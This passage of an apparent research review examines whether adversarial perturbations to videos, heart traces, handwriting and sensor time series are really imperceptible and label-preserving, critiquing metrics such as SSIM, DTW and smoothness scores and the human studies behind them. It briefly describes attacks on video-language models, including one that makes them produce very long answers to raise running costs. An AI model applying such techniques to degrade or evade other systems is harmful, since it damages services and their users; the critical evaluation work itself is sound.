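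Other recent work relies on similar evidence. *TenAd* (2025) describes its altered videos as "highly imperceptible to the human eye" because the total change is small and has low rank, so it combines only a few simple patterns. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), which tests language models that answer questions about video, describes changes within a limit of 16/255 as imperceptible, although people noticed most alterations in photographs at half that limit.

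ColorVideoVDP would be a better substitute for viewers. Its scores are in just-objectionable differences, where a gap of one unit means that 75% of people would prefer the better version. But Mantiuk and colleagues fitted it to faults such as compression and uneven displays, not to adversarial changes, and it doesn't model eye movements or the meaning of a scene. Their previous metric modelled time but was insensitive to patterns coarser than one cycle per degree, so it would probably have missed most of a whole-frame flicker. An attacker could also use ColorVideoVDP to design a change, and a good score would then be weak evidence that people can't see it.

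### Objects, movement and order

Even a perfect measure of how visible a change is would not determine whether a video keeps its label, because the label can depend on what individual frames show or on their order. One frame showing the player and the instrument may be enough to identify a video of someone playing the flute. *Video Time* (2018) notes that rearranging the frames has little effect on how accurately classifiers label videos in UCF101, a collection of YouTube videos showing 101 actions. But order matters in a video of someone opening a jar, because the same frames played backwards show the jar closing.

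Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, worked out how playing a video backwards affects every class in two datasets, Jester (hand gestures) and Something-Something (actions with everyday objects).

| Effect of reversal | Jester (27 classes) | Something-Something (174 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | 8 | 34 |
| Label becomes another class in the collection | 14 | 32 |
| Believable action outside the collection | 5 | 28 |
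| Unrealistic motion | 0 | 80 |

Mirroring the picture left to right is much safer, but it still changes the label of six classes in each collection, such as those defined by a swipe to the right. *TT-VidT* (2026) lists similar pairs for upside-down video, where "moving something up" becomes "moving something down".

Price and Damen tested the believable reversals on 257 people. For example, participants saw a real video of closing beside a reversed video of opening, without knowing that one was reversed, and chose the better example of "closing". In all 22 Jester classes and 64 of the 66 Something-Something classes, participants had no clear preference for either kind of video, so they accepted the reversed videos as examples of the new label.

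However, the criterion was lenient. A class passed if the share of judgements choosing the real video was within three standard deviations of 50%. With 200 independent judgements per class in Jester, a class could pass even if people chose the real video 60% of the time. With 120 per class in Something-Something, the cut-off would be about 64%.

People also often fail to notice that a video is running backwards. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They judged 39% of the reversed clips to be running forward and 9% of the forward clips to be reversed. Falling objects and explosions usually revealed the reversal, but back-and-forth movements did not. A reversed video can thus look real and still have the wrong label, and checking frames one at a time would miss the problem because every frame is unaltered.

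If a classifier still answers "opening" for the reversed video, it has made an invariance error, because the right answer has changed. This weakness may be common. Matta and colleagues report that *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that strong models' scores on standard tests dropped little or not at all when the frames were shuffled or reversed. When they asked models directly whether clips ran forwards or backwards, most models available in 2025 scored close to chance, and the best setting scored about 29 percentage points below people. Researchers have since trained models on this question, for instance in *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026).

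Changing the speed is usually less harmful, and Price and Damen mention it as a change that keeps the label. However, a size limit can wrongly rule out even a small change of speed. If a three-second video plays 5% faster, by the end the action is about 0.15 seconds, or four to five frames, ahead of the original. The pixels along moving edges then differ greatly from those in the original frame, although few viewers would notice the change in speed.

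Larger changes can affect the label when speed is part of what defines the action. Playing a video at $k$ times its normal speed multiplies every velocity by $k$ and every acceleration by $k^2$. At half speed, a dropped cup appears to fall with a quarter of normal gravity, and a viewer might think someone was lowering it. Walking at double speed should be less ambiguous. It would look unnatural but would still be walking, because one foot is always on the ground, unlike in running.

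### When only a few frames change

Altering a few frames rarely changes what a video shows. Viewers would easily notice one frame of random colours in a video of someone ironing, but they would still see ironing. The exceptions are actions that depend on a brief event. The Something-Something dataset has a class called "pretending to throw something", which differs from a real throw in that the object never leaves the hand. If an attacker replaces only the frames where the object leaves the hand, a real throw may become a pretended one.

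Models and people may also judge different frames. Video-language models usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, and Tang and colleagues point out that the sample may not include any altered ones. In Matta and colleagues' tests, the models received two or four frames a second. At two frames a second, a model gets six of the 90 frames in a three-second video. A viewer would see an action that took place between two sampled frames, but the model would not, so its answer would be wrong for the video even if it was reasonable for the six frames.

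Some models also average information over time. *VidDoS* (2026) reports that this averaging filters out small changes that differ from frame to frame, so a flicker that bothers people may have little effect on the model. The VidDoS attack makes models produce very long answers to raise their running costs. The original label hardly matters for this purpose because the attack can succeed even if the answer is correct.

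Even when an attack does aim to cause wrong answers, a model can answer some questions with little use of the video. In an example from *CAVALRY-V* (2025), a model still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly after the attack because it could answer from stored knowledge. In such cases, an unchanged answer isn't evidence that the model interpreted the altered video correctly.

### Text on the screen and changes of style

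Some attackers don't try to hide their changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, add lines of white text that move across the picture, like the viewer comments on some video sites. On UCF101, the comments fooled the classifier C3D in 90.1% of cases while covering 7.5% of the picture on average. They covered only 2.5% of the areas where people are most likely to look.

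White text over a dark background changes some pixels by almost their full range, so any ordinary size limit would exclude it. Chen and colleagues argue that the comments don't affect people's understanding of the video, citing how little area they cover and a computer-generated map of where people would look. They didn't ask viewers to name the actions. Their claim is plausible for most of UCF101, since a few lines of partly transparent text seldom hide a person's whole movement. It is less certain when the action depends on a small object that the text could cover, such as a ball.

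Printed patches avoid part of this problem because they are physically in the scene. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) tests patches both by rendering them on a computer and by printing and refilming them. A visible patch, like a poster on the wall, doesn't change the performer's action, though it can block the camera's view of it.

*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) changes the colours and textures of a whole video to match another image, then adds a smaller adversarial change. The resulting videos score 0.40 to 0.58 on SSIM against the originals. Their PSNR is between about 13 and 19 dB, which means root-mean-square changes of 11% to 22% of the pixel range. By these measures, the attack is far more conspicuous than the 1% flicker.

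Yet the 160 participants in the study had trouble identifying the altered videos. Half of them rated single videos for naturalness, and 51% of responses were favourable for altered videos, compared with 57% for originals. The difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.07$), but that doesn't show the two were equally natural. The modest rating for the originals also set a low standard for the altered videos to match.

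The other participants saw an original beside its altered version and decided which of them, if either, was real. Their answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the original is real | 32% |
| Only the altered video is real | 31% |
| Both are real | 25% |
| Neither is real | 4% |
| Unable to judge | 8% |

Cao, Xiao and colleagues' description of 32% as much lower than random guessing is misleading because there were five possible answers. The nearly equal shares in the first two rows are more informative, because they suggest that people who thought only one video was real couldn't tell which. This is good evidence of naturalness but not of indistinguishability, the paper's term, because participants could easily have seen that the colours differed without knowing which version was real.

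Neither group had to say what the person in the video was doing. Changing the colours should leave most actions recognisable, but the second stage of the attack carries more risk. In targeted attacks, this stage starts from a video of the class the attacker wants the classifier to report. The main experiments limited the adversarial change at this stage to 5% of the pixel range. When Cao, Xiao and colleagues raised the limit to 20%, some results looked like two videos laid on top of each other. In one example, the original showed a kick and the target was "talk". If people can make out both actions, "talk" may be a reasonable label.

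## What imperceptible means for signals people see as plots

People need a plot to see a heart's voltage or the output of a phone's accelerometer, and whoever makes the plot chooses its scale. A limit on the size of an alteration applies only to the signal's values, so two people can see the same altered signal plotted at different scales and disagree about whether the alteration is visible.

### The same change on different plots

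Suppose an attacker raises part of a signal by 0.1. On a plot 300 pixels high that spans −3 to 3, each unit takes up 50 pixels, so the line moves by 5 pixels. If the plot spans −30 to 30, the line moves by half a pixel and the change practically disappears. Plotting software often picks the range to fit the data, so one large spike from a loose electrode can make the rest of the recording look flat.

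The width of the plot matters too. A 30-second heart trace at 300 readings a second has 9,000 readings, so on a plot 900 pixels wide, ten readings share each column of pixels. If the attacker moves alternate readings up and down by 0.1, the line on the plot spanning −3 to 3 looks about 10 pixels thicker. Someone who zooms in on half a second sees a zigzag instead.

Cardiologists usually read heart traces at a fixed scale of 25 mm per second and 10 mm per millivolt, so a change of 0.1 millivolts appears 1 mm high. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* describes reports that differ in size, grid and channel arrangement, though. Accelerometer data has no usual plotting scale, and few people could tell from a plot which gesture it records.

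A line plot also makes visible some changes that would be hard to see in a picture. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows two series of numbers between −1 and 1, first as lines and then as strips of grey. The series differ by 0.1 in a few places, which is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 grey scale and 15 pixels on a plot 300 pixels high. The differences stand out much more in the lines.

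### Votes for the smoother trace

Chen, Huang and colleagues attacked a network that sorts heart traces into four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other abnormal rhythms, and noise. They suspected that the L2 norm was a poor guide to how similar two lines look, so they also tried a measure of smoothness. If $\delta_i$ is the change to reading $i$, the score is the variance of the steps between successive changes:

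$$d_{\text{smooth}} = \operatorname{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

A lower score means a smoother change. For a trace of 9,000 readings, five simple changes give these values:

| Change | L2 norm | Smoothness score, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high throughout | 9.5 | 0 |
| Steady drift from 0.1 too low to 0.1 too high | 5.5 | 0 |
| One reading 0.1 too high | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| One second 0.1 too high, with abrupt edges | 1.7 | 2.2 |
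| Alternately 0.1 too high and too low | 9.5 | 40,000 |

The score separates the constant offset from the jitter, which the L2 norm can't do. But it gives a one-reading spike and a one-second plateau the same value, because each has one jump up and one jump down.

To test the measure, the researchers made 600 altered traces by minimising the L2 norm, 600 by minimising the smoothness score and 600 by minimising a combination of the two. They recruited 57 online workers without medical training, who saw an original with two altered versions and chose the closer one. Five people judged each set, giving 9,000 answers. The majority preferred the smoothness version to the L2 version in 81.34% of sets. The published breakdown implies that the smoothness version won a smaller share of individual votes, between 64% and 78%. A majority also preferred smoothness alone to the combination in 59.67% of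 sets.

Like SMART's naturalness test, this experiment only ranks attacks, so the votes don't establish indistinguishability.

### Five medical experts

Chen, Huang and colleagues also asked three cardiologists to label 48 traces: 12 originals and three altered versions of each. The cardiologists chose from all four classes and could answer "noise" if a trace was unreadable, so this tests label choice better than the two-label version in the motion studies. All 108 labels for altered traces matched the label the same cardiologist gave the original.

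This is direct evidence of label preservation, but the sample is small. Even if the 36 altered traces were independent, a true rate of label changes as high as 8% could produce no changes among them. The traces came from only 12 originals, so the uncertainty is even greater. The cardiologists may also have recognised some traces they had already labelled.

The smoother attacks had no advantage in this test. The cardiologists kept the original label for the L2 versions too, although Chen, Huang and colleagues describe one L2 trace as having small peaks that are almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. The researchers suggest that the changes fell mostly in the valleys of the trace, while cardiologists judge rhythm by the intervals between peaks. The cardiologists evidently noticed some of the small changes, because they attributed them to instrument noise.

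Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used the same public collection of 8,528 recordings. They found that a standard attack left square waves in the trace, with flat stretches and sudden jumps that no heart produces. Their own attack smooths the change it adds to the trace, replacing each value of that change with a weighted average of its neighbours over windows of 5 to 19 readings. This attack misled the network on 74% of the traces that the network had previously classified correctly.

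Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then compared 250 altered traces with their originals. On average, they judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs. They didn't have to name the class, so a pair would count as a match even if they would have mislabelled both traces. Seeing the two together may also have encouraged them to answer "same".

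In the detection test, the clinicians tried to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs from each attack. They were right 95% of the time for the standard attack and 62% for the smooth one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Smoothing clearly made the changes harder to detect, but Han and colleagues overstate this when they call the smooth examples indistinguishable from the originals. If both clinicians judged every pair, they got 124 of 200 right, a score that guessing would match or beat less than once in a thousand tries.

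The specialist in electrical activity scored 65% and the other clinician 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people are too few to show how much clinicians vary or how well a more suspicious one would do. The two studies together relied on five experts.

Han and colleagues think people resist these attacks by relying on coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave, a small bump before each beat. A slight change can't move the tall peaks that mark the beats, but it might add or erase a P wave, which is often only a millimetre or two high on paper. So labels based on the spacing of the beats are probably safer than those based on the P wave.

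Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, changed a live signal, which avoided the question of how to label the altered trace. They injected a disturbance into the readings from an electrode on a volunteer with no heart disorder, so every beat was normal. During two minutes with 40 injections, the classifier reported three to five more abnormal beats on average than without them. The researchers limited the height of the disturbance mainly to stop the software from counting it as an extra heartbeat. They concede that a specialist looking at the trace would be suspicious, so the change was far from imperceptible.

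### Smooth changes or fast ones

The preference for smoothness extends beyond heart traces. *Fre-CW* (2025) describes earlier work by Pialla and colleagues that added a smoothness penalty to a standard attack on time series. But in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same square waves, arguing that people notice the shifts in level, which are low-frequency, and that rapid oscillation is harder to see because it looks like noise.

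SFAttack therefore removes the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the change, or everything slower than one cycle in eight readings. Han and colleagues' averaging does nearly the reverse, shrinking a change that alternates with every reading to about 4% of its original size.

Square waves can support either argument because they contain both slow and fast changes. In a wave with equal high and low stretches, 81% of the power is in the slowest component, and the faster components make the sharp corners, which averaging rounds off. SFAttack's filter removes the flat stretches and leaves bursts of ripple where the jumps were.

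The numerical measures can't settle the dispute because each is built on an assumption about the answer. For example, a ripple that completes one cycle every six readings has a smoothness score nearly 2,300 times as high as a sway of the same height that takes 300 readings per cycle. Yet SFAttack's filter would keep the ripple and remove the sway.

Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on heart traces, gestures and speech sounds, but not with human viewers. They report that, compared with other attacks, its changes had an L2 norm about 17.4% smaller, a lower DTW distance and less low-frequency content. The reduction in low-frequency content follows from the attack's filter, and it is evidence of invisibility only if low-frequency changes are easier to see.

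The case for smoothness has the better human evidence for heart traces, from the online workers' votes and the two clinicians. However, nobody in either study saw a trace from SFAttack. Smooth changes did better than square waves and the stray peaks of the L2 attack, but they might not do better than a fast ripple.

Both sides could be right about different signals. Suppose a signal is flat apart from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If an attacker moves alternate readings up and down by 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 0.206, which nobody would see. If the attacker instead raises 400 successive readings by 0.05, their average rises by five times its standard error, and a viewer might see a step.

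In a clean heart trace, by contrast, a slow sway is harder to notice because the baseline often drifts as the patient breathes, while a ripple stands out on the smooth line between beats. A viewer who zooms out, however, may see the ripple only as a slightly thicker line. Showing viewers both kinds of change, on clean and noisy signals and at several zoom levels, would test this explanation.

SFAttack also risks changing the true label for a reason unrelated to frequency. It concentrates its changes on shapelets, the stretches of a series that best distinguish one class from another, and pushes the series towards the most similar other class. Changes to shapelets are the most likely to alter what the series shows, and the study includes no check by a person who could read the signals.

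### Handwriting that anyone can read

A tablet records handwriting as a series of pen positions, so handwriting is a time series too. But its plot is the written character itself, so anyone who can read can check the label at a glance.

Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, criticise ordinary attacks for making the strokes visibly jittery. Their attack inserts and deletes points instead. It places each new point halfway between two neighbours, on the line that already joins them, so the drawing doesn't change. Deleting a point from a straight stroke doesn't change the drawing either, but deleting one from a curve cuts off a corner.

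A size limit on changes to the pen positions would be a very poor test of whether these edits are visible. In a straight stroke with points 1 mm apart, if the attacker inserts a point near the start and deletes one near the end, the 40 points in between each move one place along the list. Each is then about 1 mm from the point that used to hold its place, so the change has an L2 norm of roughly 6 mm even though the drawing looks exactly the same.

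Some characters fooled the network after one insertion and one deletion. These look nearly identical to the originals, so they are convincing examples of network error. Other characters needed many edits. The attack deletes the points that matter most to the network's answer, and these tend to lie next to each other, so repeated deletions can flatten a curve. The network often read altered 9s as 1s or 7s, and if the loop of a 9 had collapsed into a line, a human might read it the same way.

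Tamura and colleagues compared small images of the characters using the L2 norm and SSIM, rather than asking readers. On the letters and digits, their attack had average SSIM scores of 0.75 to 0.81, while most of the jitter attacks scored below 0.65. These scores suggest that the shapes changed less, but they don't show whether a change is a harmless wobble or a missing loop. The researchers leave human evaluation to future work and propose testing how natural the writing looks. That test wouldn't check the label, because a 9 turned into a neat 7 would still look natural.

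### Changes as small as the instrument's noise

Some signals have almost no human viewers, such as the recordings used to align bent crystals at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber, a process called channelling. Operators rotate each crystal to find the right angle while two monitors record particle losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that classifies stretches of these recordings as channelling, partial channelling or none.

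They based their size limit on the noise in normal recordings, not on what people can see. Beam fluctuations affect both monitors, so one part of the change must be shared by both channels and can be up to 0.10 of each channel's standard deviation. A further 0.02 can differ between channels to allow for electronic noise.

This gives the limit a physical justification that 8/255 lacks. Noise in a monitor doesn't turn the crystal, so an altered recording still comes from the same alignment. Experts had labelled the original recordings despite noise of this kind and would probably give the altered ones the same labels, though the researchers didn't ask them to.

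The limit restricts each reading but not the pattern across readings. An attacker can push the electronic part of 100 successive readings upwards, whereas independent noise would push all 100 upwards about once in $10^{30}$ tries. The altered recording can therefore keep its label even though the instrument would almost never produce it.

Preparing the data for the network rules out other changes, because the software rescales each stretch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker alters one rescaled value even slightly, the average is no longer 0, and no recording could have produced that input. When Fink and colleagues ignored this and several other constraints, the network seemed to resist the attack on only 9.5% of test recordings. After they discarded changes that were impossible or had no effect on the real system, the figure rose to 76.7%, so most of the apparent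 errors came from invalid inputs, even though the changes looked small.

The operators mostly watch a plot of the network's class probabilities, which the software updates with each new reading. Sudden swings in that plot could therefore reveal an attack even if the recording looked normal. Fink and colleagues require successive probabilities to change smoothly, and say operators would be unlikely to find rapid oscillations plausible. In one demonstration, a single change to a recording switched the network's classification from "channelling" to "partial channelling" for several successive stretches, without erratic swings.

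### Forecasts, where there is no label

A forecasting model predicts future values instead of choosing a class, so there is no original label to preserve. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, use two error thresholds. An attack succeeds if the model's error is acceptable on the original history and unacceptable on the altered one. They measure both errors against what actually happened next.

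Su and colleagues' models predict the next 96 values from the previous 96, then move forward one step and repeat. Each value therefore appears in up to 96 overlapping inputs. Ordinary attacks alter each input separately, so they might raise Monday's noon reading from 50 to 54 in one input and lower it to 46 in the next. A real database holds only one value for Monday noon, so Su and colleagues require every input to use the same altered value, which a computer can check without anyone looking at a plot.

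They also cap each change at 10% of the value, but the size of that cap depends on where the scale's zero is. The cap is 2 degrees for a temperature of 20 °C, but 29 degrees for the same temperature written as 293 kelvin.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) hides an attack in another way, by altering a few related series and leaving the one the attacker wants to disrupt untouched. An analyst who checks only the target series will find nothing wrong with it, however large the changes are elsewhere.

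Su and colleagues' attack, which had full access to the models, increased the average squared error by 9.5% to 25.7%, depending on the dataset. Some of this increase may come from models responding reasonably to the altered history. If an attacker makes the past four days of electricity use look 10% higher, which the cap allows, a sensible forecaster will predict higher use tomorrow. That prediction will be wrong but reasonable given the history, just as a cardiologist can read an edited trace correctly and be wrong about the patient. To distinguish reasonable responses from model errors, researchers could give the altered history to experienced human forecasters and check whether their predictions shift as much as the models' do.

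## Distances built for time series and the labels they protect

Because few people can read an accelerometer plot, researchers have looked for a distance that could replace a human judge. The best-known candidate is dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches two series in time to match them as well as possible, then compares their values. DTW is much less sensitive to delays than the L2 norm, but for some signals the length of a delay determines the label.

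### Matching a delayed spike

The L2 norm compares the first reading with the first, the second with the second, and so on. DTW can match one reading with several neighbouring readings in the other series. The matching has to start with the two first readings, end with the two last, include every reading and never go backwards in time. Each matched pair costs the squared difference between its values, and the DTW distance is the lowest total cost of any permitted matching. (Some researchers take the square root of the total.)

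Suppose an attacker delays the spike in $x = [0,0,1,0,0]$ by one step, giving $x' = [0,0,0,1,0]$. To find the distance, one fills in a grid in which $C_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ readings of $x$ with the first $j$ readings of $x'$:

$$C_{i,j} = (x_i - x'_j)^2 + \min\{C_{i-1,j},\ C_{i,j-1},\ C_{i-1,j-1}\}$$

| Original ↓ / altered → | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
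| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom-right entry is the DTW distance, which is 0. The original's second zero matches two zeros in the altered series, the spike matches the spike, and the original's last two zeros both match the altered series' final zero. If the attacker deletes the spike instead, the original's 1 has to match a 0, which adds 1 to the distance.

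| Altered series | L2 | DTW |
|---|---|---|
| Spike one step later: [0,0,0,1,0] | 1.41 | 0 |
| Spike twice as long: [0,0,1,1,0] | 1 | 0 |
| Spike deleted: [0,0,0,0,0] | 1 | 1 |
| Spike in last place: [0,0,0,0,1] | 1.41 | 2 |

Deleting the spike produces a smaller L2 distance than delaying it. If the label is "contains a spike", deletion should count as the larger change, and under DTW it does. DTW also helps with handwriting: for the edited pen stroke that looked unchanged despite an L2 norm of about 6 mm, the square root of the DTW total is only about 1 mm. However, DTW doesn't distinguish a short spike from a long one, and it gives a large distance for a delay if the spike reaches the end of the recording.

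### The case for DTW

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, used this distance to build an attack and a training method, together called DTW-AR. They argue that a change within an L2 limit can alter a series' true class. In WISDM, a collection of phone-accelerometer recordings of everyday activities, they found recordings of different activities that were an L2 distance of 2 or less apart. Standard attacks needed a limit of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the recordings.

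An L2 limit of 2 around one of those recordings therefore includes a real recording of a different activity, so a change within the limit can alter the label. But this doesn't show that any attack produced such a recording. A WISDM recording has 600 numbers, so an attack that moves it a distance of 2 is unlikely to move it towards one particular neighbour by chance.

Belkhouja and colleagues also prove a theorem about what an L2 limit leaves out:

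$$\{x' : \mathrm{DTW}(x,x') \le \delta\} \supset \{x' : \|x'-x\|_2^2 \le \delta\}$$

Every series within the L2 limit is also within the DTW limit, because DTW uses the permitted matching with the smallest total difference, and pairing the readings one to one is permitted. The DTW limit usually allows other series as well, but if the original series is completely flat, both limits allow the same series.

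The researchers take the theorem as a sign that DTW suits time series. It shows that an attacker who searches only within an L2 limit can miss candidates. But the larger DTW set also contains every label-changing series in the L2 set and possibly more, so it may protect labels less well. DTW protects labels better only if researchers can lower $\delta$ and still keep the harmless changes. They can for the spike, because a DTW limit of 0.5 allows the delay and excludes the deletion, while any L2 limit that allows the delay also allows the deletion.

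Whether this works on real data depends on how well DTW separates the classes. One test, which follows from Tramèr and colleagues' argument about perfect distances, is to give each new input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour and measure how often that label is correct. Belkhouja and colleagues report this accuracy for DTW.

| Collection | Nearest neighbour under DTW | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
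| AtrialFibrillation | 38% | 40% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 95% |
| ERing | 85% | 94% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 70% |
| RacketSports | 75% | 86% |

They present these figures as a reason to use neural networks. The figures are also evidence against using DTW to judge labels, since on Epilepsy the nearest labelled recording belonged to the wrong class 44% of the time. A small enough limit on DTW distance might still preserve labels, because the nearest recording can be quite far away.

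The rest of the evidence comes from classifiers. DTW-AR's attack always fooled the network it was designed against. Training on the altered series raised accuracy on unaltered ones from 70% to 75% for Heartbeat and from 40% to 42% for AtrialFibrillation, which has only 15 test recordings. Training on L2-based attacks lowered accuracy on at least one collection, and the researchers suspect that wrong labels confused the network. That is plausible, but adversarial training often reduces accuracy somewhat even when the labels are correct.

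No people judged the altered series. Belkhouja and colleagues tested whether their trained networks could recover the "true" labels, but they copied those labels from the unaltered series, so the test assumes that the alterations preserved them. They also concede that a matching which pairs a few readings with very many can produce a series unlike the original. DTW therefore needs an extra limit on stretching, and they add one by excluding such matchings.

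### A longer pause in the heartbeat

On a heart trace, each beat has a small P wave, then a short flat stretch, then a tall main peak. The PR interval is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the main peak. Doctors usually consider 120 to 200 milliseconds normal in adults and call a longer interval first-degree heart block.

Suppose an attacker lengthens the flat segment before the main peak so that the PR interval grows from 160 to 240 ms, and shortens the pause after the beat by the same amount. At 300 readings a second, this moves 24 flat readings from after the peak to before it. DTW can realign the flat parts, so the DTW distance is zero, or nearly zero in a real, noisy trace.

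The table compares this with two other changes to a simplified one-second beat. The main peak is a triangle 1 millivolt high, the P wave is a triangle 0.1 millivolts high, and each lasts 80 ms.

| Change | L2 | DTW | Effect on the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace 0.1 mV higher | 1.7 | about 2.7 | none |
| P wave erased | 0.28 | 0.08 | may suggest a different rhythm |
| Main peak 80 ms later | 4.0 | 0 | normal interval becomes prolonged |

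The harmless change has the largest DTW distance of the three. An L2 limit of 1 would at least exclude the late peak, but no DTW limit can, because the late peak's DTW distance is zero. DTW also does not measure irregular gaps between beats, one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation.

The usual remedy is a warping window, which forbids matching readings that are more than $w$ steps apart. A window of fewer than 24 readings stops DTW from matching the late peak to the original one. But a harmless change can shift beats much further. If longer pauses between beats slow the heart from 70 to 67 beats a minute, which is equally healthy, the beats at the end of a ten-second trace are more than 0.4 seconds, or 120 readings, late. A window wide enough to allow this drift is five times as wide as DTW needs to match the dangerous late peak.

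Choosing a distance means assuming that certain changes don't change the label. Using DTW assumes that timing doesn't matter, which is reasonable for a gesture performed slowly but wrong for the PR interval in an ECG. Using L2 assumes the same about small changes in value, which is wrong for the P wave.

### Averages, spread and smoothness

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, proposed limiting summary statistics instead. Their framework, TSA-STAT, requires each chosen statistic $S_i$ to stay close to its original value in every channel:

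$$|S_i(x') - S_i(x)| \le \varepsilon_i$$

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). The root mean square adds little to the first two, because its square is the sum of their squares.

None of these statistics depends on the order of the readings. The late main peak doesn't change any of them, and neither would shuffling the whole trace, which would leave no recognisable heartbeat. TSA-STAT's attack doesn't shuffle readings, so its altered series may look much more like the originals than the limits require, but the limits can't guarantee that resemblance.

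Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself and normally changes when the readings are shuffled. They left it out of the final set, having chosen statistics by how well their search could satisfy them, not by whether the statistics preserved labels.

TSA-STAT's evidence resembles DTW-AR's. In the Chlorine Concentration collection, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other, about the average size of a standard attack's changes. Training on TSA-STAT's altered series raised one network's accuracy from 90% to 97% on the Synthetic Control collection. This suggests that the copied labels were mostly good enough to learn from, but it doesn't show whether any particular label is correct.

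Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, mention two further criteria from earlier work, smoothness and bounded variation. The variation of a change $\delta$ is the sum of its jumps from one reading to the next:

$$V(\delta) = \sum_i |\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}|$$

In a small study, cardiologists kept their labels after both smooth and rougher changes. Smoothness also offers no protection if the feature that matters is itself smooth. The smoothness score is the variance of a change's jumps from one reading to the next. Erasing the 0.1-millivolt P wave scores only about a twelfth as much as adding a single stray reading of the same height, so a limit strict enough to forbid the stray reading could still let an attacker remove the P wave.

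GENADA's attack follows neither criterion. In its basic form, it moves every reading up or down by the L-infinity limit, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.4 on rescaled series. If the rescaling gives a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, each reading moves by about a third of the signal's typical variation. When one reading moves up and the next moves down, the added perturbation jumps by twice the limit.

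Baronov and colleagues concede that the attack can leave visible artefacts. They measure how often predictions change, how much accuracy falls and how long the attack takes. On the Strawberry dataset, the attack changed up to 97% of one classifier's predictions. None of these measures shows how many of the altered series should have kept their original labels.

### Closer to which class?

The measures so far compare an altered series with its own original. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, instead compare it with whole classes. Their camouflage coefficient is

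$$\mathcal{C}(x') = \frac{\|x'-m_y\|/d_y}{\|x'-m_t\|/d_t},$$

where $y$ is the original label and $t$ the after-attack label. For each class, $m$ is the average of its series and $d$ is the typical distance of its members from that average. Dividing by $d$ stops a widely spread class from seeming far away. If an altered series is 2 units from the original class's average and 3 from the wrong one's, and the spreads are 4 and 3, the coefficient is $(2/4)/(3/3) = 0.5$.

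A coefficient below 1 means the altered series is relatively closer to its original class. Wang and colleagues say an attack with a coefficient above 1 has partly failed, because the classifier's new answer is no longer surprising. This criterion addresses label preservation unusually directly. By this standard, their own attack partly fails on average for two of their ten main collections, with coefficients of 1.13 and 1.60.

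The judge here is a very simple classifier that assigns each series to the class with the nearer average and has no option to reject both. For a series far from both classes, the two distances are nearly equal, so the coefficient approaches $d_t/d_y$. Meaningless noise is therefore rated well camouflaged whenever the original class is more widely spread than the other.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 65 volunteers, using ECG200, a two-class set of heart traces. The volunteers saw each of seven altered traces drawn over examples of the original class and over examples of the wrong class, and chose which class it fitted better.

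| Trace | Original class | Wrong class | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 37 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 47 | 13 | 5 |
| 6 | 55 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 31 | 28 | 6 |

TSFool's coefficients on this collection average 0.63, which should mean that most of its altered traces fit their original class. The volunteers disagreed on traces 1 and 2 and were almost evenly split on trace 7. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement to count a label as changed. If the same threshold applies to kept labels, three traces kept their label, one changed label and three were undecided.

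Wang and colleagues count five successes out of seven as support for the coefficient. But they don't give the coefficient for each trace, so readers can't check whether the two failures had higher values. The volunteers also didn't classify any unaltered traces. Some of those may look more like the other class too, in which case the attack didn't cause all the disagreement.

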